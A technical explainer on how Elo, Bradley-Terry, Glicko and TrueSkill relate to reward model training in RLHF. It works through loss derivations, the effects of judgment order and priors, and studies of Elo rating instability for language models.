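# Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and TrueSkill as sources of reward model training targets

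## From human comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people would like that response. Developers use this number to train language models further. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most of the examples a reward model learns from are pairwise judgments, in which a person, or another AI system acting as judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie.

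Chess federations and video game companies have long needed to turn the results of games between two players into one rating per player. Bradley-Terry, a statistical model from 1952, fits scores to all the results at once. Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, updates two players' ratings after each game. Glicko, also from chess, adds a measure of how uncertain each rating is, and so does TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live. Some AI developers have used these systems to turn judgments into a score for each response, and then made training data for a reward model from the scores. The choice of system can matter only if the pipeline includes a rating step, and the most common pipeline doesn't include one.

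### How people judge responses

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of video clips. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because comparisons were easier to give in some domains and equally useful for learning what people wanted.

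With language models, people compare texts instead of clips. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with models at the AI company Anthropic. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more helpful and honest one or, in a separate task meant to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which left no ties, and weighted the rest equally regardless of strength. Their first dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness.

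*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes other interfaces that use a five-point scale, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Developers commonly reduce ratings on either scale to a preference label, a pair of responses with one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

To collect comparisons faster than one pair at a time for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It then converted each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. No response receives a score at this stage, because each pair records only which response the contractor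 ranked higher. Pairs from a single ranking cannot form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whereas separate judgments of the same three responses can.

The labels are noisy, however developers collect them. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found agreement of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If every pair were equally hard, the 72.6% figure would mean that roughly one judgment in six goes against what most contractors would say. Collecting more judgments per pair would average out such errors, but it would not remove a bias that labelers share. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

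### The reward model and its loss

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Call that number r. Before training it carries no information about quality. Training adjusts the model so that r tends to be higher for chosen responses than for rejected ones, and it does so by making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the preference labels:

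$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid, or logistic, function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.5 and the rejected response 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −1, the probability about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69.

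The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in scores has size 1 − σ, which determines how strongly each comparison corrects the scores. In the example, the size is 0.27 when the model ranks the pair correctly and 0.73 when it ranks the pair incorrectly, so the correction is almost three times as strong for a mistake. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all the scores so that responses written by their own labelers averaged zero.

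The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

If each strength is written as e raised to the power r, dividing the numerator and denominator by i's strength turns the Bradley-Terry probability that i is preferred to j into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual judgment. Minimizing it over a dataset is maximum likelihood estimation, as Lambert shows step by step. Researchers therefore call this a "Bradley-Terry reward model", and it remains the most common kind.

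This procedure works even when labels contradict each other. If ten people judge one pair and seven prefer A, a developer can train on all ten labels. The average loss for that pair is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by about 0.85, which makes σ equal to 0.7. The reward model in effect averages the labels during training, and nobody computes a score for A or B beforehand.

Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit the training labels and predict new ones less well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. This also meant the reward model had to process each response only once. In a test that split the labelers into five groups, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of judgments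 by labelers in their training data and 69.6% of judgments by labelers they had not seen, which is close to how often the labelers agreed with each other.

### Where a rating system comes in

In this pipeline, each human judgment is used directly as a label. When a person prefers A to B, the dataset lists A as chosen and B as rejected, and the reward model trains on that entry. Elo and Glicko have no part in producing the labels, so replacing one with the other would not change them. Bradley-Terry is used only as the form of the loss for learning from these labels.

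Christiano and colleagues compared their predicted rewards to Elo ratings. A difference in Elo points estimates the probability that one chess player beats another, and a difference in predicted reward estimates the probability that a person picks one clip over the other. They meant this as an analogy and computed no Elo ratings for their clips.

Five years later the analogy had become a label. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built a dialogue agent called Sparrow at DeepMind, described its reward models as "Bradley-Terry (Elo) models" and named the main term of their training formula "Elo RM loss". Sparrow's raters picked the best of several responses, and the researchers paired that response with each of the others, so that a choice among four gave three pairs where InstructGPT's ranking of four gave six.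 To each pair they added a distractor, a response from an unrelated conversation. The loss compares the exponentiated score of the best response with the sum over all the candidates:

$$-\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

With two candidates, this is exactly the reward model loss above. When raters marked every option as bad, the researchers added a phantom option with an "Elo" of 0, so that the real ones had to score below it. A neural network outputs all of these Elo scores. Sparrow's training has neither of the features that make Elo a rating system in chess, which are running ratings and an update after each result.

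A rating system matters only when someone pools many judgments into scores and then acts on the scores. Suppose judges compare each pair of four responses once. A beats B but loses to C and D, while B beats both C and D. The usual pipeline labels A as chosen over B because A won their comparison. A developer who pools the judgments first would label B as chosen, because B won two of its three comparisons and A won only one. The pooled label may well be better if the verdict between A and B was a mistake, but it depends on the method of pooling.

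Developers use pooling in four places: when they score several responses to one prompt, score whole AI models, choose which pairs to judge, and reward a group of responses during reinforcement learning.

The choice of rating system affects a reward model most directly when developers score several responses to one prompt. They collect judgments comparing, say, eight responses, compute a score for each, and pair high scorers with low scorers to make preference labels. Some train on the scores themselves. According to Lambert, the widely used UltraFeedback dataset pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly selected lower-rated one. UltraFeedback is an imperfect example because its scores are ratings of single responses, but developers would turn Elo or Bradley-Terry scores into labels the same way. If two rating systems rank the responses differently, the response labeled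 as preferred can change.

Scores for whole AI models are far more familiar because public leaderboards use them. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, evaluators compared each pair of models on at least ten projects. The researchers then fitted Bradley-Terry scores, which they called Elo scores "for ease of understanding". Such scores evaluate finished models and are not normally used to train reward models. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from two different models, then used each judgment as a separate label in the reward model's training data and also pooled the judgments into Elo scores for the models. One unit of reward model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, but the Elo scores were not used to make the labels.

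Judgments cost money, so developers also use scores to decide which pairs are worth judging. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to judge the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most, though this made performance worse in some tasks. One method in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws random samples from each response's range of plausible rewards and selects the responses with the highest and lowest samples. Both methods use reward models to estimate uncertainty, although Glicko and TrueSkill provide comparable estimates. *PrefPO* (2026) does use Elo, but to improve prompts rather than responses. Each version of a prompt starts at 1500 points, the two highest-rated versions are compared, and the ratings are updated with a K-factor of 32 (the constant that sets how far one result shifts a rating). The researchers saw no noticeable gain over picking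 versions at random. In uses like these, a rating system affects which pairs get labeled, but the judge still decides which response in each pair is the chosen one.

The newest use of these methods is in reinforcement learning, where pooled scores can replace the reward model altogether. Algorithms such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) generate several responses to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. An AI judge can compare the responses in pairs, and the pooled results then serve as rewards. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of pooling, including Elo. *RankBuffer* (2026) includes a simpler method for comparison, which ranks the responses by win rate, the share of comparisons each one won, and maps first place to a reward of 1 and last place to −1. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgments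 per prompt. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) instead uses three short tournaments totaling 21 judgments, and reports better results. Pooling errors directly affect the language model's update, whereas a reward model trained on many prompts can average out a bad label.

### Many games per player, or one

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares two uses of Bradley-Terry in AI development. The first is rating models in a chatbot arena, where the public compares responses from anonymous AI models. The players are the models, and the aim is to estimate one strength for each, with no need to predict the strength of a model that has not played. In the paper's example, 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. The second use is reward modeling, where each player is a response to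 a particular prompt. A response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons, and the reward model must then score responses that nobody has judged.

The usual dataset has too few comparisons to estimate a separate strength for each response. The number of random comparisons needed to recover N strengths grows at least as fast as N log N, and the best known methods need N log³ N. For 1,000 responses, N log N is about 6,900, ignoring constant factors, while the usual dataset would hold 500 comparisons. If A beat B in the only game either of them played, the best-fitting strength of A relative to B is infinite, and no result connects A and B to C and D, which played only each other.

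A reward model uses regression to compute r from features of the text, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar responses. Sun and colleagues point out that sports analysts do much the same when they predict a new team's strength from its line-up or funding, and that statisticians had worked out the simplest version, which uses a weighted sum of features, by 1973. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) likewise describes the reward model as the regression variant of Bradley-Terry. A chess rating system applied to the same comparisons would use only which response won, not the text of the responses.

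A longer version of the same study, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), gives the assumptions needed for Bradley-Terry to describe human judgments. Each response must have a fixed true value, each annotator must add a personal bias to it, and the difference between two biases must follow a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give a slightly different curve. Sun and colleagues think the exact curve matters little, because a reward model used to pick out good responses only needs to put them in the right order. Preference labels depend even less on the exact scores, since two rating systems with different scores produce the same labels if they rank the responses alike and the developer selects pairs by rank.

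Most published tests of rating systems on AI output rate models rather than individual responses, and their findings may not carry over to responses, mainly because each response is compared far fewer times. A model with 26,000 matches against opponents of equal strength has a win rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 Elo points. For a response compared once with each of seven others, the standard error is about 19 percentage points, or about 130 Elo points, and changing a single verdict moves its win rate by 14 percentage points. A weakness in a rating system that shifts a model's rating by a few points, too few to reorder a leaderboard, could therefore shift a response's rating much more and reverse a label.

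However, two responses to one prompt can differ far more than two leading models do on average, for instance when one response is wrong, and a wide gap is still detectable when judgments are quite noisy. A developer with eight responses can also have every pair judged equally often, which removes the distortions that arise when some players meet only weak opponents.

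## Elo and Bradley-Terry: one curve fitted in two ways

Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same formula for the probability that one item beats another, but they estimate the scores in that formula differently.

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1929 to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952. Neither they nor Arpad Elo cited Zermelo, and they may not have known of his paper, according to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* (most authors date the paper to 1929). In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), Elo recalls chairing a committee that reviewed the US Chess Federation's ratings in 1959 and finding that no system then in use was based on measurement theory. The federation adopted Elo's replacement in 1960, and the World Chess Federation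 followed in 1970.

### The shared curve

In Elo, every item has a rating R. When A meets B, their ratings imply an expected score for A, which is simply A's probability of winning if ties are impossible:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. After the result, A's rating changes by

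$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is the K-factor. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K at 32, a favorite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for winning and drops about 24 for losing.

Bradley-Terry gives A a probability of σ(r_A − r_B), the logistic function of the difference in scores. Writing 10 as e raised to the power ln 10 turns Elo's formula into the same expression:

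$$E_A = \sigma\left(\frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(R_A - R_B)\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\, r + \text{constant}.$$

One unit of r, known as a logit, equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Many systems choose the additive constant so that the average rating is 1500.

Elo first built his rating system on the normal curve. Almost all Elo users now use the logistic version, as *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) notes. The switch rarely changes the scores much, since models fitted with the two curves are usually very similar (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

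### One Elo update is one gradient step

Bradley-Terry scores are the ones that make the observed judgments most probable. If i beat j in w_ij judgments, the probability of the whole set, called the likelihood, is

$$\prod_{i,j} \sigma(r_i - r_j)^{w_{ij}}.$$

The negative logarithm of this product is the reward model loss from the previous section, summed over all the judgments, but with a separate adjustable number r for each response instead of a neural network's output.

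Gradient descent reduces a loss by moving each adjustable number a small step against the slope. For a single judgment between A and B, with S equal to 1 if A won and 0 if B won, the loss is

$$\ell = -S \log E_A - (1-S)\log(1-E_A), \qquad E_A = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ). Applying the chain rule to both terms gives the slope of the loss with respect to A's score:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_A} = -S(1-E_A) + (1-S)E_A = E_A - S.$$

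For B the slope is the same with the sign reversed. A gradient step of size η (the learning rate) therefore changes A's score as follows:

$$r_A \leftarrow r_A + \eta\,(S - E_A).$$

Multiplying both sides by 174 to convert to Elo points gives Elo's update, with K = 174η. A K-factor of 32 is a learning rate of about 0.18. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.06 to 0.23, which corresponds to K-factors from 10 to 40. Since K is a learning rate, developers can tune it by checking how well the ratings predict held-out judgments, as *Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017) suggests. Elo's update matches a gradient step exactly only for the logistic curve. With the normal curve, a true gradient step has an extra factor that varies with the rating gap, which Elo's original update omits.

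### A single pass or a full fit

Ordinary gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss computes the gradient over all the judgments, updates the scores, and repeats until they stop changing. Elo updates the current ratings after each judgment, using only that judgment's gradient, as *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) describes.

The Bradley-Terry likelihood contains only the counts w_ij, so the order of the judgments cannot affect the fitted scores, but it can affect Elo ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and two people judge the pair. The first prefers A, which moves the ratings to 1516 and 1484. The second prefers B. A's expected score is now 0.546, so A loses 17.5 points and finishes at 1498.5, against 1501.5 for B. Each response won once, so Bradley-Terry gives them equal scores, while Elo ranks B higher because its win came last.

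With a fixed K, Elo ratings also never settle. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) studies the case where results follow the Bradley-Terry model and play continues indefinitely. The ratings keep fluctuating, and even their long-run averages differ somewhat from the true values. The paper proves upper limits on the average squared bias and on the variance, both proportional to the step size. Averaging the ratings over time removes most of the fluctuation, and a smaller step reduces the bias. The proof covers a variant of Elo that caps the ratings, though the researchers found the cap unnecessary in practice when the step was small enough.

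A smaller step also makes ratings take longer to move away from their starting values. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where the public compares AI models, *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) found that ratings with the largest fixed step settled fastest but predicted results worst. Steps that shrank over time gave much smoother scores. In chess, K should not shrink to zero, because players improve and decline, and old results should gradually lose their influence. The text of a response never changes, so a developer who rates responses with a fixed K sacrifices accuracy to track changes that don't occur.

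With few judgments, the larger problem is that Elo has barely started to converge. At K = 32, a judgment between similar responses closes roughly 5% of the distance between a rating and its eventual value, if the opponents' ratings don't change. After seven judgments, the rating has covered only about 28% of the distance. A developer could go through the same judgments many times with a shrinking step, but that is a slow way to fit Bradley-Terry.

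Elo's main advantage is cost, because each judgment changes only two numbers. Bradley-Terry needs repeated passes over the data. Setting the slope of the full loss to zero gives one equation per item, known as a score equation:

$$W_i = \sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here W_i is the number of comparisons that item i won, and n_ij is the number of judgments between i and j. At the optimum, each item's actual wins equal the wins its score predicts. Zermelo also found a way to solve these equations. In terms of strengths p = e^r, it replaces each strength by

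$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij}/(p_i+p_j)}$$

and repeats until nothing changes.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the equations into a faster rule with the same solution. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it converged in 12 iterations on average, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's. On 247,531 comparisons of 9,097 photographs, it needed 22 iterations instead of 911. The time per iteration grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so fitting eight responses with 28 judgments takes almost no time. Computing time is a reason to prefer Elo on a gaming platform that must update millions of players' ratings as they play, but not for a finished set of judgments.

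Newman's rule, the fast method, can fail to converge if it computes all the new strengths from the old ones simultaneously. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows this, and shows that the rule needs to update the strengths one at a time. The algorithm as printed in *iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024) updates them simultaneously. In that pipeline, annotators judge every pair among several responses to a prompt, and Newman's rule fits Bradley-Terry strengths to their judgments. The strongest and weakest responses become the training pair, with the fitted gap between them as the target.

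Simultaneous updates can fail to converge even with two responses. If A wins seven of ten judgments, its strength should be 7/3, or 2.33, times B's. Starting from equal strengths, simultaneous updates make the ratio alternate between 5.44 and 1 forever, while updating A first and then B gives 2.33 in a single pass. With eight responses of similar quality and every pair judged equally often, the swings shrink to about a seventh of their size at each pass, so simultaneous updates would usually converge.

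### When every pair is compared equally often

Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* begins with the usual chess tournament, in which every player meets every other the same number of times and organizers rank the players by games won. Bradley-Terry produces the same ranking in such a balanced design, which can be proved in a few lines.

Suppose judges compare every pair m times, with no ties. The score equation becomes

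$$\frac{W_i}{m} = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The sum leaves out a different item in each equation. Adding σ(r_i − r_i), which is ½, to both sides fills the gap:

$$\frac{W_i}{m} + \frac{1}{2} = f(r_i), \qquad f(x) = \sum_{j} \sigma(x - r_j).$$

The function f is the same for every item and increases with x, so an item with more wins has a higher score, and two items with equal wins have equal scores. According to Glickman, Zermelo proved this first, Lester Ford found it independently in 1957, and Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that no other model based on score differences has this property in general.

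In a balanced design, every pair of responses is judged equally often, so each response has the same number of comparisons and ranking by wins is the same as ranking by win rate. A developer who makes labels from the ranking alone will get the same labels from Bradley-Terry as from counting wins.

Only the spacing between scores can differ. Suppose there are four responses and one judgment per pair. A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A. B and C each have two wins, and A and D have one each. By symmetry, a single gap g separates the upper pair from the lower pair, and the Bradley-Terry score equation for B is 2 = ½ + 2σ(g). This gives σ(g) = 0.75 and a gap of ln 3, or 1.10 logits, which is about 191 Elo points. The win rates are 67% and 33%. A single Elo pass with K = 32 would leave a gap of around 30 points, depending on the order of the judgments. A developer who uses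 the size of the gap as a training target, or discards pairs below some minimum gap, would get different training data from each method.

The proof covers Elo when the user applies all the updates as a batch and repeats until the ratings stop changing. It does not cover a single pass, which can rate one item above another with equal wins, as the example with two judgments showed. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings stop changing exactly when predicted and observed win totals match, which is the Bradley-Terry condition. Who beat whom therefore affects the fit only through these totals, which matters when preferences form cycles.

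### When some pairs are missing

Once some pairs have more judgments than others, f is no longer the same for every item and the rankings can differ. Suppose judges compare A with B ten times, and A wins six. They compare B with C ten times, and B wins nine. They never compare A with C.

| Response | Wins | Comparisons | Win rate | Bradley-Terry score, in Elo points relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
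| A | 6 | 10 | 60% | +70 |
| B | 13 | 20 | 65% | 0 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 10% | −382 |

B has the highest win rate because half its comparisons were against C, a weak response, while A was compared only with B. Bradley-Terry adjusts for opponent strength and ranks A first, since A won six of its ten comparisons with B, and the best-fitting gap is ln(6/4), or 0.41 logits. A label based on win rate would therefore mark B as chosen over A, while a Bradley-Terry label would mark A as chosen. If judges then compared A with C ten times and A won nine, the design would be balanced, A's win rate would rise to 75%, and the two methods would agree.

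Bradley-Terry gets this case right because it can estimate A's strength against C even if they never play each other, by adding the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. The estimate depends on the assumption that gaps add up, and Tang and colleagues constructed five players, numbered from best to worst, for whom it fails. Only four of the ten possible pairs ever meet. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of games, which puts 3 ahead of 5 by 4.6 logits. Player 2 never meets 5, but beats player 4 in 70% of games, and 4 beats 5 in 51%, which puts 2 ahead of 5 by only 0.9 logits. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks 3 far above 2, although 2 would win 60% of games between them. More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited games. Ranking by win rate also puts 3 above 2, and wrongly puts 4 above 2 as well.

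### Infinite scores and how to prevent them

Bradley-Terry has no finite best score for a response that wins every comparison. The score equation sets the response's predicted wins equal to the number of comparisons, so every predicted probability would have to be exactly 1, which no finite score can produce. Raising the score always makes the data slightly more likely, so the best score is infinite. For a response that always loses, it is minus infinity.

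Ford gave the general condition for finite scores. For any split of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that it isn't enough for comparisons to link all the items, because wins must connect them in both directions. The condition is more likely to fail when items differ greatly in strength or when there are few comparisons.

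The fit normally fails for individual responses. Four responses with one judgment per pair have 64 possible sets of results, and only 24 of them satisfy Ford's condition, so the fit would fail 62.5% of the time even if judges flipped coins. More consistent judges make failure more likely. If a labeler ranks several responses and the developer splits the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the top response is always unbeaten. The data then give the order of the responses but put no upper limit on the gaps between them, so every fitted gap is infinite.

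Software may report an infinite score as a finite one. Zermelo's algorithm would need infinitely many iterations to reach an infinite score, so a program that stops after 1,000 returns a large number that depends on when it stopped. Newman's rule reaches infinity in one step, by dividing by zero. The printed *iREPO* algorithm includes no safeguard against infinite scores, even though it selects the strongest and weakest responses, which are the most likely to have won or lost every comparison. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, by Butler and Whelan, describes a graph procedure that finds which estimated probabilities are 0 or 1 and still completes the analysis.

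The more common fix is a prior, an assumption about the scores made before any judgments come in. Newman assumes that a response's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving every response two fictitious games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. No response then has a perfect record, and every response is linked to every other by a chain of wins through the average opponent, so a finite optimum always exists. A penalty on the squares of the scores, which developers often call regularization, has much the same effect.

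Whoever fits the model chooses the strength of the prior, and with little data that choice largely determines the spacing between scores. If A beats B in the only judgment, the fitted gap is infinite without a prior. The table gives the gap for three strengths of prior, where a fraction of a game counts as a fraction in the likelihood.

| Fictitious games per response | Gap between A and B | Predicted chance that A beats B again |
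|---|---|---|
| 0.1 won, 0.1 lost | 479 Elo points | 94% |
| 1 won, 1 lost | 183 Elo points | 74% |
| 10 won, 10 lost | 32 Elo points | 55% |

One Elo update with K = 32, starting from equal ratings, also gives a gap of 32 points. A single pass with a small step thus acts like a strong prior that pulls every rating toward its starting value. It also keeps Elo scores finite, because no win can add more than K points. Seven straight wins at K = 32 add at most 224.

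In a balanced design, a prior that treats all responses alike changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. It adds the same increasing function to f for every item, so the earlier proof still holds. With missing pairs, a strong enough prior can reverse a label. In the example where A won six of ten judgments against B, and B won nine of ten against C, Bradley-Terry ranks A first if the prior adds fewer than about seven wins and seven losses per response, and B first if it adds more. A heavy prior pulls all the scores together until nearly every opponent is treated as average, so B's nine wins over a weak response count almost as much as wins over an average one. With half as many judgments and the same win rates, a prior half as strong would reverse the order.

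A prior also produces a comparison where the data provide none. If judges compare A only with B and C only with D, plain Bradley-Terry cannot compare A with C, because the likelihood does not depend on where one pair's scores sit relative to the other's. If A and C each win their only judgment, Newman's prior gives them equal scores, but only because it assumes that both pairs center on the same average. This problem always arises between responses to different prompts, since judges compare only responses to the same prompt. Elo's common starting rating makes the same assumption, so each prompt's responses average 1500 points, even if one prompt's responses are all excellent and another's are all poor.

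## When the order of judgments changes the chosen response

Elo ratings depend on the order of the judgments, so reordering the judgments can change a preference label. Suppose responses A, B and C all start at 1500 with K = 32, and judges prefer A to B, then B to C, then C to A.

The first judgment puts A at 1516 and B at 1484. B then beats C, which is still at 1500. B's expected score was 0.477, so it gains 16.74 points and rises to 1500.74, while C falls to 1483.26. In the last judgment, C beats A after trailing it by 32.74 points. C's expected score was 0.453, so it gains 17.50 points and finishes at 1500.77, while A finishes at 1498.50.

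The cycle could just as well have started with either of the other judgments:

| Order of judgments | A | B | C | Highest over lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 1498.50 | 1500.74 | 1500.77 | C over A |
| B beats C, C beats A, A beats B | 1500.77 | 1498.50 | 1500.74 | A over B |
| C beats A, A beats B, B beats C | 1500.74 | 1500.77 | 1498.50 | B over C |

In every order, including the three not shown in the table, the highest-rated response won the last judgment and the lowest-rated response lost it. If a developer labels the highest-rated response as chosen and the lowest-rated as rejected, the label repeats the last judgment. Bradley-Terry scores all three responses equally because each won once and lost once in a balanced design.

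The top and bottom ratings differ by only 2.27 points, and the top two by only 0.03. A developer who drops pairs with small gaps would drop these, but one who goes by rank alone would keep them. A smaller K also helps. Halving K to 16 cuts the gap between top and bottom to 0.56 points, about a quarter of its size, but only halves the gap that one judgment creates between two new responses, from 32 points to 16.

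Ties in the number of wins are common. When judges compare every pair once, a single cycle in their judgments guarantees that at least two responses have the same number of wins. Bradley-Terry gives those responses equal scores, while Elo usually ranks one above the other because of the order of the judgments. A lead of one win is worth about K Elo points and usually remains when the judgments are reordered.

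The order of judgments can also occasionally put the response that most people rejected ahead. Suppose ten people compare A with B and six prefer A. Bradley-Terry puts A 70 points ahead in any order. Elo with K = 32 puts A 90 points ahead if A's six wins come last, but B 6 points ahead if they come first. Only two of the 210 possible orders put B ahead, so a random order would rarely reverse this label. But judgments often arrive in batches, and if one annotator finishes a batch before another with different tastes starts, the wins for each response will tend to cluster.

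### The first systematic test on language models

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, ran the first systematic test of how order affects Elo ratings of language models. They simulated 1,000 judgments between two models at each of several win probabilities for the better model, from 51% to 90%. They then shuffled the outcomes up to 10,000 times, resetting both models to 1400 and recomputing the ratings for each shuffle, with values of K from 1 to 64. Each shuffle contained the same outcomes, so any difference in ratings between shuffles with the same K came from the order.

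When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. Near 50%, a single order often put the wrong model ahead, and a higher K made this worse. The instability leveled off at around 100 shuffles, so the researchers advise averaging ratings over at least that many. They also recommend a small K for closely matched models and a larger K when one is clearly better.

Elo has trouble with close matches because it discounts old results quickly. If two models meet only each other and K is 32, each new judgment shrinks the influence of earlier ones on the rating gap by about 9%. After 1,000 judgments, the last 25 account for roughly nine-tenths of the gap. A 51% chance of winning corresponds to a true gap of 7 points, but the gap from a single order is typically off by about 75 points. Averaging 100 orders reduces the typical error to 7.5 points, about as large as the gap itself,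 so 100 shuffles are not always enough. The number a developer needs depends on K and on how close the items are.

Human judgments gave similar results. Flan-T5-XXL beat a smaller model from the same family in 64% of comparisons, and its lead was stable across settings. Two versions of Dolly split their comparisons 51 to 49, and their ratings were volatile until the researchers averaged over 100 orders with a fairly small K. In a longer version of the study, published in 2024, Boubdir and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude-1 stayed ahead of Claude-2.1, which it had beaten 59 to 41, but the ratings of two GPT-4 versions that split 51 to 49 were again unstable in a single order.

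### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging ratings over N random orders divides the random error from ordering by the square root of N. In the three-response cycle, averaging over all six orders gives every response a rating of exactly 1500, which agrees with Bradley-Terry.

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) rated nine language models on joke writing and averaged their Elo ratings over ten shuffles of the judgments, with K = 32. This reduces the random error from ordering only to about a third of what a single shuffle gives, but the paper used the averaged ratings as a check on its main ranking, which came from Bradley-Terry.

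Braun and Forell (2025), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, also averaged Elo over multiple orders of the judgments to rate single texts, as Boubdir and colleagues advised. They had several AI judges compare summaries of researchers' expertise. The judges compared every pair equally often, so counting wins would have given the Bradley-Terry ranking without shuffling.

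Averaging ratings over many shuffles of the judgments cannot make up for having too few judgments. The 2024 study required at least 300 comparisons per pair of models. With 300, a win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a 51–49 split barely indicates which model people prefer. Enough shuffles will produce a stable ranking from such a split, but another 300 comparisons might well reverse it.

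Averaging over shuffled orders also does not correct ratings that have not yet moved far enough from their starting values. In one of Boubdir and colleagues' simulations, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and A never meets C. With K = 1 and 100 shuffles, C's average rating was 1361 and B's was 1343, so the weaker model led by about 19 points. The standard errors were around half a point, so random ordering was not the cause. With K = 16, B led by 8 points, close to the true gap of 7.

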